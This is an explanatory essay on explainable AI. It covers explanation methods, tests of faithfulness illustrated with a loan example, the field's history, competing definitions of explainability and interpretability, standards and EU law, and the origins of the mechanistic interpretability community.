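# Explainable AI: competing definitions, and methods that do not carry over between architectures

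## What explanation methods try to do

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. An explanation method is any procedure that produces information meant for that purpose. The information can be a coloured overlay on a photograph, a ranked list of reasons for refusing a loan, a few examples from the system's training data, or a description of what one part of the system does. People want explanations for different reasons. A doctor may want to check that a suggested diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, while a lender may have a legal duty to give reasons. Two methods run on the same model often disagree, and *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this undermines the reason for using them.

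### Why the parameters are not an explanation

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means running the function on many examples and adjusting the parameters until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down a rule for producing those outputs. Developers can inspect every parameter of the finished model, but a single parameter usually means nothing on its own.

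*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A printout of all those operations would be a complete explanation, since anyone could reproduce the output from it, but it would be useless. Gilpin and colleagues think the field's basic challenge is that accurate descriptions of a network are hard to read, while readable ones often don't let anyone predict what the network will do. An explanation method therefore has to discard nearly all of the computation, and methods differ in what they keep.

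What an explanation can keep depends on the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its operations. A few architectures recur in the literature, and one of them is not a neural network.

A decision tree runs an input through a series of yes-or-no questions ("is income below 30,000?") to reach a prediction. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the predictions of many trees. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for a method to measure.

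A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The responses keep the layout of the image, so a position in a deep layer still corresponds roughly to a region of the image.

Transformers underlie today's large language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and mixes information between them through an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes a set of weights over the tokens and uses them to blend the tokens' contents. Image transformers often include a class token, an extra token that corresponds to no patch and gathers the information for the final answer.

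A state-space model processes a sequence one token at a time, updating a fixed-size running summary called the state. In its basic form, it computes no attention weights.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone above a certain risk. US law requires the bank to tell a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The bank can get these reasons in two ways.

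A lender can use an interpretable model, which is designed to be simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule. Lenders have long done this with scorecards, which add up points for factors such as income and debts, so anyone can see where an applicant lost points. Or the lender can use a larger model that wasn't designed to be readable and compute a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the model is trained.

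An applicant refused a loan wants to know about that one decision, while a regulator may care more about how the model treats debt across all applicants. Researchers call these local and global explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, observes that users tend to want global explanations while they are learning a system and local ones once they are working with it. One kind can't replace the other, because debt may matter little on average and still be the whole reason for a particular refusal.

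The bank also has to decide how much access to give. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor could submit altered versions of the application and see how the risk score changes. LIME, a well-known example, does this many times with small alterations and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A model-specific method needs access to a particular internal structure, such as attention weights, and can run only on models that have it.

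Model-agnostic methods are therefore a safe choice when architectures change, but only in the narrow sense that they will always run. An auditor who wants to know what the score would be without the applicant's low income has to substitute some other income. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses the values of an approved reference applicant. The official guidance on the US rule gives two other benchmarks as examples: the average among applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the average among all applicants. Different benchmarks can give different principal reasons for the same refusal.

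### The main families of method

Most methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one output. Families of methods differ in how they compute these scores.

- Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each input value changed very slightly.
- Activation maps show which regions of an image drew the strongest relevant responses from a network's internal filters.
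- Attention maps display the weights with which a transformer mixed its tokens.
- Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules until it reaches the input.
- Some methods hide parts of the input, by deleting or replacing them, and record what happens to the output.
- Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it influenced an output.
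- Work on internal components tries to establish what individual neurons, attention heads or other parts of a network do.

For the refused applicant, most of these methods would return a list of factors such as income and debt. Training-data attribution would return the records of past borrowers that did most to raise the risk score. A study of components might return a group of neurons, which would not help the applicant but could be very useful to the bank's engineers.

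### Faithfulness, and why it is hard to check

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, contrasts this with what a human would do given the same input. People easily confuse the two. "Too much debt" sounds like the right explanation for a refused loan to a loan officer, because loan officers refuse people for that reason. If the model reacted to the applicant's postcode instead, the explanation is convincing but false, and an applicant who pays off the debt will be refused again. Shanklin and colleagues raise the legal concern that a creditor could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

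Researchers can't check an explanation of a large trained network against the correct one, because the correct one isn't known. Instead, they test it indirectly by altering the input and checking whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. One difficulty is that there are several ways to run this test.

An invented model shows how they differ. It starts every applicant at a risk of 0.1, then adds 0.6 if the applicant has a low income, missed payments, or both, and 0.2 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems gets 0.9. We can compare two explanations that each name a single factor.

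| Factor named | Risk if only this problem remains | Risk if only this problem goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Short credit history | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The sufficiency test keeps only the named factor and checks whether the score stays high. Low income does much better than short credit history on this test. The comprehensiveness test removes the named factor and checks whether the score falls. Here short credit history does better, and low income does as badly as possible because the missed payments keep the risk at 0.9 without it. The ranking reverses even though neither test contains an error. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between either of them and a third, which measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of many alterations.

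They argue that a faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but that faithfulness doesn't determine which claim to make. "Low income was enough for a high score" and "a short history made a difference" are both true of the invented model. They would choose between such claims according to how the explanation will be used. That seems right but incomplete, because the use may not settle the choice, and they concede that parts of the loan case remain unresolved. Shanklin and colleagues cite more pessimistic researchers, who doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph networks.

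Another problem with all tests of this type is that the altered input may resemble nothing in the training data. If an application has a blank where the income should be, the output may reflect the blank more than the role of income. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that training covered the alterations used in the test. Few existing models would meet this requirement for the usual alterations, which is a reason to build new models differently.

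Lee and colleagues made models for which the correct explanation is known. They set the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network carries out one simple piece of reasoning, and checked whether attribution methods recover it. One case imitates a medical model for which a heart rate of zero is highly informative. It tests for a weakness in some methods, which may give a zero score to any input whose value is zero. If the researchers had instead planted a pattern in artificial data and trained a model on it, the model might have learned something else, and they would have wrongly faulted a faithful method. They also found an implementation discrepancy in a popular software library. Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it, because a method that passes on a small hand-made network may still be wrong about a large trained one.

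Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper against post hoc explanation. They argue that if a simplified stand-in for a model were completely faithful, the original would have been understandable all along, so any stand-in worth having is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This objection is stronger against methods that offer a substitute for the whole model than against narrow claims. For example, the claim "Without the short credit history the risk would have been 0.7" is exactly true and doesn't replace the model.

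### From expert systems to language models

The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but work on explaining AI programs is much older. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections by applying several hundred hand-written rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, recounts that Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule to help debug the program. The team then had the rules translated into English for doctors, and Randall Davis expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

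*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a program asks a doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on, under which an infection from outside the hospital, together with three facts already established about the organism, would be strong evidence for a certain family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the next goal in the chain.

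Faithfulness was hardly an issue, because the explanation was the rule itself, but users still found the answers unsatisfactory. The rules did not include the medical reasons behind them, and the same short question could mean four or five different things depending on what the doctor already knew.

Research on explanation continued through the expert-system years. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) mentions a 1991 framework, Explainable Expert Systems, that was already part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. But the models that later replaced expert systems learned their parameters from data and had no rules to print.

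In 2016 DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, listed the questions users should be able to get answers to, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The slides also plot learning techniques by accuracy and "explainability", with the most accurate techniques scoring worst on explainability. People still reproduce versions of this chart, but the slides label its explainability axis "notional".

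Work on DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described three strategies: altering deep networks to learn more explainable features, training models with a more readable structure, and treating any model as a black box and inferring an approximate explanation from its behaviour. They also insisted that only experiments with human users could show whether an explanation worked. This standard differs from faithfulness, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

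Post hoc methods spread quickly in these years. Afroogh and colleagues attribute this largely to the DARPA programme, which they say made interpretable models an afterthought, although such models were one of its three official strategies. They also list LIME among the techniques it funded, but Gunning and Aha cite LIME as an example of promising research that already existed when DARPA planned the programme.

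Language models can now write explanations of their own answers, but fluent text is no evidence of faithfulness. Gilpin and colleagues had already described systems that learned to produce "because" sentences from large collections of human-written explanations, and this training rewards sounding like a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out how neurons, layers and attention heads jointly produce an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* returns to the older idea of building the model so that it can be understood.

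Three problems have persisted through these changes. The first is that researchers have no agreed definition of "explainability" or "interpretability". Some treat the words as synonyms, while others distinguish between them, though not always in the same way.

Some explanation methods do not carry over between architectures because they depend on features that one architecture has and another lacks. A method that displays attention weights has nothing to display in a basic state-space model. A method that depends on the spatial layout of a convolutional network may still run on a transformer but produce a picture that no longer means the same thing.

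The third concerns whether an explanation is about the model or the data. Suppose the bank's model doesn't use postcode, but postcode and income are correlated in the bank's records. A method that averages the scores of applicants who share a postcode will attribute part of the score to postcode, while a method that changes the postcode and reruns the model will attribute none. Attributing part of the score to postcode is a mistake if the question was about the model, but not if it was about the data.

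## How definitions of explainability and interpretability differ

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing "explainability" and "interpretability" refer to. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a survey of education research, lists 15 distinct definitions of explainable AI. Some describe a field of research, others a set of methods or an ability that machines have. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 common terms that authors often use interchangeably, including "intelligibility", "transparency" and "comprehensibility". They also found many circular definitions, such as defining something as explainable when we can interpret it.

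More careful definitions differ mainly in whether they treat explainability or interpretability as a property of the model, of the explanation, or of the explanation together with the person who receives it.

### Interpretability as a property of the model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that interpretability isn't one concept. He challenged the common claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, are interpretable while neural networks are not. People who made this claim rarely said what would make it true. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc interpretability, which covers other information people can get from a trained model through text, similar examples or pictures. He then distinguished three senses of transparency.

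- A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, though both are algorithmically transparent. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which sense they mean.

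Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "interpretability" more narrowly than Lipton, excluding what he calls post hoc interpretability. For Rudin, an interpretable model is usually one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people already know about the domain. A lender, for example, might require that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise. For data in tables, using few factors is often a good constraint, since people can handle only about seven things at once. Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because the right constraint depends on the domain.

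Rudin also objects to calling a second model that imitates the first an "explanation". Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though that rule would misdescribe how the first model computes them. Rudin would call the rule a summary of predictions, or a trend. Her objection seems right about imitation models, but many explanation methods don't build one. She separately objects that heatmaps leave out too much.

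### Interpretability as a property of the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They don't specify whose ability this is, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Their definition of interpretability gets most of its content from the tests they propose.

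In forward simulation, one of the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Ideally, the result depends only on the quality of the explanation, which may be the model itself or something computed afterwards. A small decision tree and a heatmap can therefore be judged by the same standard, which Rudin's definition does not allow. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept tests without people, such as counting how many factors a model uses, preferably after experiments have shown that the count corresponds to how well people understand the model.

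"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that not every system needs to be interpretable. People can trust software that sorts letters by postal code, even without explanations, because the task is well studied. Interpretability is needed when designers can't fully specify what they want, for example because they can't list every way a credit model might discriminate.

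In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition that lawyers, sociologists and doctors could share with engineers. They invited 18 experts to an online meeting in April 2021 and covered eight disciplines. They started from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory while keeping every theorem valid. By analogy, they call an AI system interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language people understand "without affecting the validity of the system".

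Taken literally, this definition is very strict because it makes faithfulness a condition of interpretability. But Graziani and colleagues sometimes relax it to allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible, without saying how much validity can be lost. Nearly every explanation of a large network is an approximation, so the relaxed version would usually apply.

### Definitions that include the audience

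*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) first describes interpretability as a passive property, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything the model does to clarify how it works. Because clarity depends on the audience, the paper then defines explainability as the details or reasons a model gives to make its workings easy for a given audience to understand. On this definition, the same printout could make a credit model explainable to its developers but not to applicants.

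Their definitions change within a page. After describing interpretability as passive, they define it as an ability to explain, in almost the same words as Doshi-Velez and Kim. They also describe explainability as an interface that must be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. Their main definition of explainability does not explicitly require accuracy, which matters a lot for models that write their own explanations.

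Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote three conflicting distinctions between explainability and interpretability, then add their own. In theirs, explainability provides insights to a target audience to fulfil a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the domain. For example, a list of blood measurements might be highly interpretable to a specialist but barely interpretable to the patient. Saeed and Omlin call their distinction "not ideal" and offer it as a first step.

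Sokol and Flach go furthest, and treat explainability as a process that has to end in someone understanding something. They summarise it as an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

Sokol and Flach describe explainability as reasoning about transparent information from the model, in light of what the recipient already knows. The recipient can do all of this reasoning, or an algorithm can do part of it. To check whether the recipient has understood, Sokol and Flach would question them as a teacher examines a pupil, because a person can recite an explanation without being able to apply it to a new case.

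Under this definition, an explanation can fail because its recipient misunderstands it. Sokol and Flach mention a finding by Bell and colleagues that drawings of decision trees mislead people without technical training, who assume that the first question in the tree concerns the most important factor. The drawing shows the model correctly but does not explain it to them. A developer therefore can't establish explainability by inspecting the model, and has to test people from each intended audience.

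### Which word depends on the other

Some authors treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Graziani and colleagues include Murdoch and colleagues in this group, along with Miller, whose work draws on the social sciences. They found that more papers distinguish the two terms than equate them, but authors who distinguish them disagree about which comes first.

Some researchers treat interpretability as the basis of explainability. Sokol and Flach describe a version by Montavon and colleagues, in which interpretation maps something abstract, such as a predicted class, into terms a person can understand. An explanation then lists the factors, stated in those terms, that contributed to a particular decision. Graziani and colleagues also say that a system's outputs must be interpretable to be explainable. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision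 making, Gilpin and colleagues consider interpretability insufficient for trust and also want explainability, to summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour.

The reverse view starts from explanations. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, interpretability is the ability to explain, so researchers must first work out what a good explanation is. Saeed and Omlin also put the explanation first, since they define interpretability as a grade given to insights that already exist. Rudin instead treats the two as alternatives. A lender can build an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation, or give up interpretability and rely on a separate explanation.

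These differences are hard to track through the literature, even with the help of a review. Sokol and Flach cite "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" as a definition of explainability that Miller adopted from Biran and Cotton. Graziani and colleagues give the same words as Miller's definition of interpretability. Neither attribution is exactly wrong, since Graziani and colleagues also report that Miller equates the two terms. But they list Lipton both among the authors who use the terms interchangeably and, later, among those who clearly distinguish them.

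### Four systems, seven definitions

The practical effect of the definitions is easier to see when we apply them to particular systems.

The first model is a decision tree with five nodes. It refuses a loan if the applicant has missed payments. Otherwise, it refuses if the applicant's income is below 30,000 and accepts if not. The second is the same kind of tree with several thousand nodes. The third is a neural network that classifies photographs and comes with a heatmap, an overlay showing which pixels mattered most. The fourth is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

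Most of these definitions were written for older systems, so the conclusions about the language model come from applying the definitions' wording and are not the authors' judgements.

| Definition | Five-node tree | Tree of several thousand nodes | Image classifier with heatmap | Language model that writes out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Interpretable: simulatable | Decomposable, but not simulatable as a whole | Post hoc interpretability only | Post hoc interpretability only |
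| Rudin | Interpretable | Not interpretable where a small number of factors matters | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable if people can predict its outputs | Likely to fail if people must work from the whole tree | Depends on what people can predict from the heatmap | Depends on what people can predict from the text |
| Graziani and colleagues | Interpretable | Interpretable by the general definition, but too complex for their class of interpretable models | Explainable, not interpretable | Interpretable only if the text is a valid translation |
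| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretable | Interpretable in a weaker sense | Explainable to an audience that finds it clear | Explainable by the main definition, doubtful by the one that requires accuracy |
| Saeed and Omlin | Both, for people who know what the inputs mean | Hard to interpret without a further tool | Explainable if it meets a need; interpretability varies with the viewer | Explainable if it meets a need, and easy to interpret |
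| Sokol and Flach | Explainable to people who can read a tree | Not explainable until an algorithm condenses it | Explainable only if the viewer comes to understand the model | Explainable only if the reader comes to understand the model |

A small decision tree poses few problems, though some lay readers misjudge its first split. Some researchers limit the size of their trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, adopts Lipton's three senses of transparency and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

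Definitions of interpretability disagree about large decision trees because they are easy to use but too big to understand all at once. A perfectly balanced tree with 4,095 nodes reaches any decision after 11 questions, so a clerk could check one refusal in a minute or two, but nobody could keep all the nodes in mind. For this reason, Lipton suggested that simulatability might come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He also thought that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

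An odd consequence of Graziani and colleagues' definition is that someone could write out every path through the tree in plain English, preserving validity perfectly, but hardly anyone could understand the result. Sokol and Flach would instead have an algorithm search the tree for a neighbouring endpoint with a different outcome. The applicant would then learn that the same application would have succeeded with a higher income.

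Whether a heatmap counts as an explanation depends on what a person wants to know. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A viewer who had only the heatmap could not tell which label the network preferred, so the heatmap would probably fail forward simulation as well. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, give a subtler case, in which a heatmap highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as evidence for "young adult". The network may have responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile, and the heatmap doesn't show which.

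But Longo and colleagues also describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in pictures of horses. In that case, a developer needed to see only the location highlighted by the heatmap. This can count in the heatmap's favour under definitions that mention a need or an audience, but not under Rudin's. In their classification table, Graziani and colleagues list heatmaps as providing explainability but not interpretability. Their text recommends methods that explain single predictions as the better route to interpretability, though the table lists none of these methods as providing it.

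For the language model, the main question is whether a definition requires the explanation to be true. Readers usually find written reasoning easy to follow, and Saeed and Omlin's definition of interpretability requires almost nothing else. Saeed and Omlin also ask whether an explanation is reasonable for the model's decision, but a reasonable explanation can still be false. Lipton saw this problem in an earlier system, where one model chose actions in a game and another learned to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations.

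In forward simulation, a reader predicts a model's output from its input and an explanation. When the explanation is a chain of thought, it normally leads up to the answer, so the reader can predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the model. Counterfactual simulation is a better test because the reader has to say what would have changed the answer.

A definition that requires faithfulness doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, report that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness for chains of thought. The paper, which Rudin co-wrote, still prefers interpretable models where they are feasible, but it accepts that no one knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design, and that post hoc methods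 are often the only tools available.

### Standards and law

Standards bodies and legislators write definitions for organisations that have to act on them, so a useful question is what the lender or its model supplier would have to produce under each text.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology published in 2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. A note adds that this doesn't involve arguing that the result was the best one. If a lender's model rejected a loan application, a short list of factors, such as missed payments and low income, would meet this definition. The lender wouldn't have to describe the model's internal workings.

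Working definitions from the drafting of ISO/IEC TS 6254, a more detailed specification on explainability, were more demanding. They defined explainability as a system's ability to give the reasons for its behaviour correctly and in good time, and to show how different inputs could lead to different outcomes. Giving an applicant a list of factors would no longer be enough, because the applicant would also need to be told what would have changed the decision. Interpretability was defined as how easily a stakeholder could understand this information, which is close to Saeed and Omlin's definition.

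The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. Under these definitions, the supplier of a lending model would provide explainability by showing engineers how the model computes a risk score, and interpretability by telling loan officers what a score of 0.7 means for a lending decision. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the terms almost the other way round, treating the transparency of the model itself as part of interpretability.

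An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312, 2021), is more useful for systems that explain themselves. Under its four principles, a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended recipients can understand them, they correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system operates only within the conditions it was designed for. The first principle doesn't require the reasons to be correct. A language model that writes out its reasoning meets the first principle and may well meet the second, but researchers dispute whether it meets the third. Separating these conditions seems better than using one word for all of them, because an auditor can then say which one a system failed.

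The EU's AI Act defines neither "explainability" nor "interpretability" in its list of definitions. Article 13 obliges suppliers to design high-risk systems whose operation is transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions covering things such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, along with any information needed to interpret its output. It is unclear how far this obliges anyone to run an explanation method. When a system assesses a person's creditworthiness, which is generally a high-risk use, good documentation and training for loan officers might be enough.

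Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person who suffers certain seriously adverse decisions based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a lender uses such a system to refuse a loan, the lender must provide the explanation, though it may need information from its supplier. A general manual is unlikely to be enough, because the applicant is asking about one refusal. The article doesn't specify a method for producing the explanation, or how closely the "main elements" must follow the model's computation.

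The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. The right it grants applies only to decisions that involve high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that an applicant could do much with it before the postponed rules take effect.

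None of these texts requires an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. A lender could comply with all of them using a large network and a post hoc explanation, if the explanation was good enough.

### Whether the field needs one definition

In 2023, Longo and colleagues, 19 researchers from several disciplines, still listed the use of terms among the field's unresolved issues. Two of them, Javier Del Ser and Francisco Herrera, had helped write Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition four years earlier.

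Graziani and colleagues make a practical case for a common vocabulary. In EU legislation, "transparent" suggests meaningful information about the logic of a system, while developers take it to mean that someone can understand and simulate the mechanics. In their analogy, an engineer asked about a car's transparency would think of pistons, while a legislator would think of whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer. If the two agree that a system must be transparent, they may have different requirements in mind.

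There is also a scientific case for agreeing on definitions. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished once people had formalised what they were trying to achieve. Saeed and Omlin relay a complaint from earlier reviews that, without a satisfactory definition, nobody can tell whether a new method explains models better than the old ones. Legislators and standards bodies will keep setting definitions whether or not researchers agree. Academics, unlike companies, often can't afford to help draft standards, so a divided field may end up with definitions it had little part in choosing.

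Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They draw on a theory from the sociology of technology, which holds that social groups first understand a new technology in different ways and its meaning settles later, in a process called closure. Forcing closure too early may stifle innovation and lock in premature conclusions. For example, a definition written around feature attribution might have left little room for later work on the internal components of networks. Ehsan and Riedl also think researchers can use the variety of meanings to make progress without waiting for consensus.

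I think Moshkovitz and colleagues give the best answer to them. They argue that building more methods may not lead to consensus in explainability research, as it did in deep learning, where techniques worked long before anyone had a theory of them. Deep learning researchers could measure whether predictions improved. Explainability researchers have no comparable measure of progress, so more methods could add to the confusion, and variety is much less useful when no one can tell which variants are good.

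Those who want several definitions can cite Graziani and colleagues' attempt to unify them. Their taxonomy has a global definition of interpretability and separate entries for EU law, symbolic AI and sociology. In the sociological entry, interpretability must define a relationship of trust between human and machine, which is very different from translating a system's working principles. Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another. Such a taxonomy could still help people from different fields talk to each other, but it records their disagreement more than it removes it. A shared definition also wouldn't settle which test of faithfulness to use, since the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests are both precisely defined and can still rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

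Lipton and Moshkovitz et al. both suggest a more modest rule, that each paper should state exactly what it means. Moshkovitz et al., who found formal definitions in only 11% of the papers they surveyed, want authors to specify what they are explaining and to whom. Their example of good practice is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Researchers who disagree about the meaning of "explainability" can still check whether a method has found that change. This rule works well for research papers, where authors can choose a definition to suit the problem, but it is less useful to a legislature, which needs one definition for lenders, hospitals and employers.

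## How separate research communities formed, and what surveys of them show

People disagree over terms partly because explainable AI involves many fields. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the disagreement to distinct stakeholder communities. This is plausible for lawyers and engineers, who want different things from an explanation. It is a weaker explanation for the best-documented split in the field, between two groups of researchers who both studied the internals of language models, often with the same methods.

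### Where "mechanistic interpretability" came from

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of this split. Both had published in the older of the two groups, so they are not neutral, though they give the newer group a lot of credit.

The older group grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016 its members were analysing what neural networks had learned about grammar. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave the subject its own track.

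At the time, "machine learning" mostly meant work on images. Saphra found that among papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The dominant explanation method in computer vision was the heatmap computed from gradients, and a growing number of papers had cast doubt on it. In March 2020, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI began publishing work that traced how the neurons of an image network combine into small working parts called circuits. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work and has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish it from heatmaps.

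The approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 several of these researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, whose inner workings NLP researchers had been studying for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the Anthropic researchers' goals and methods directly continued those of the NLP researchers.

The two groups had little contact, and many NLP researchers didn't know the other community existed. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. They joined the field because they believed language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

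Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that "mechanistic interpretability" now has.

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from its input to its output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
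- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on the interpretability of AI models, especially language models.

Suppose a linguist trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The linguist's work is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on which research community the linguist belongs to.

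That last criterion is strange, but people have applied it. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, avoided a strict definition and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. One method he discussed, activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on another input to find out which ones change the output. Nanda counted the method as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper that he credited with introducing it.

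### What the newer community rediscovered

The credit for activation patching was also wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

In 2023, Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, led to many follow-up papers, but NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings since 2018. Probes also came back into use, along with a known problem. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and some had begun to check probes by intervening on the network. Researchers now ask for the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders.

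These examples vary in strength. Activation patching is clearly one method with two accounts of its origin. Saphra and Wiegreffe show that interest in sparse encodings predates the later methods, but they don't compare those methods with the earlier ones, and the later ones may have added a good deal. They also quote NLP researchers who complained on social media that the newcomers reinvented tools and ignored about five years of papers. These posts are better evidence that the researchers were annoyed than that work was duplicated.

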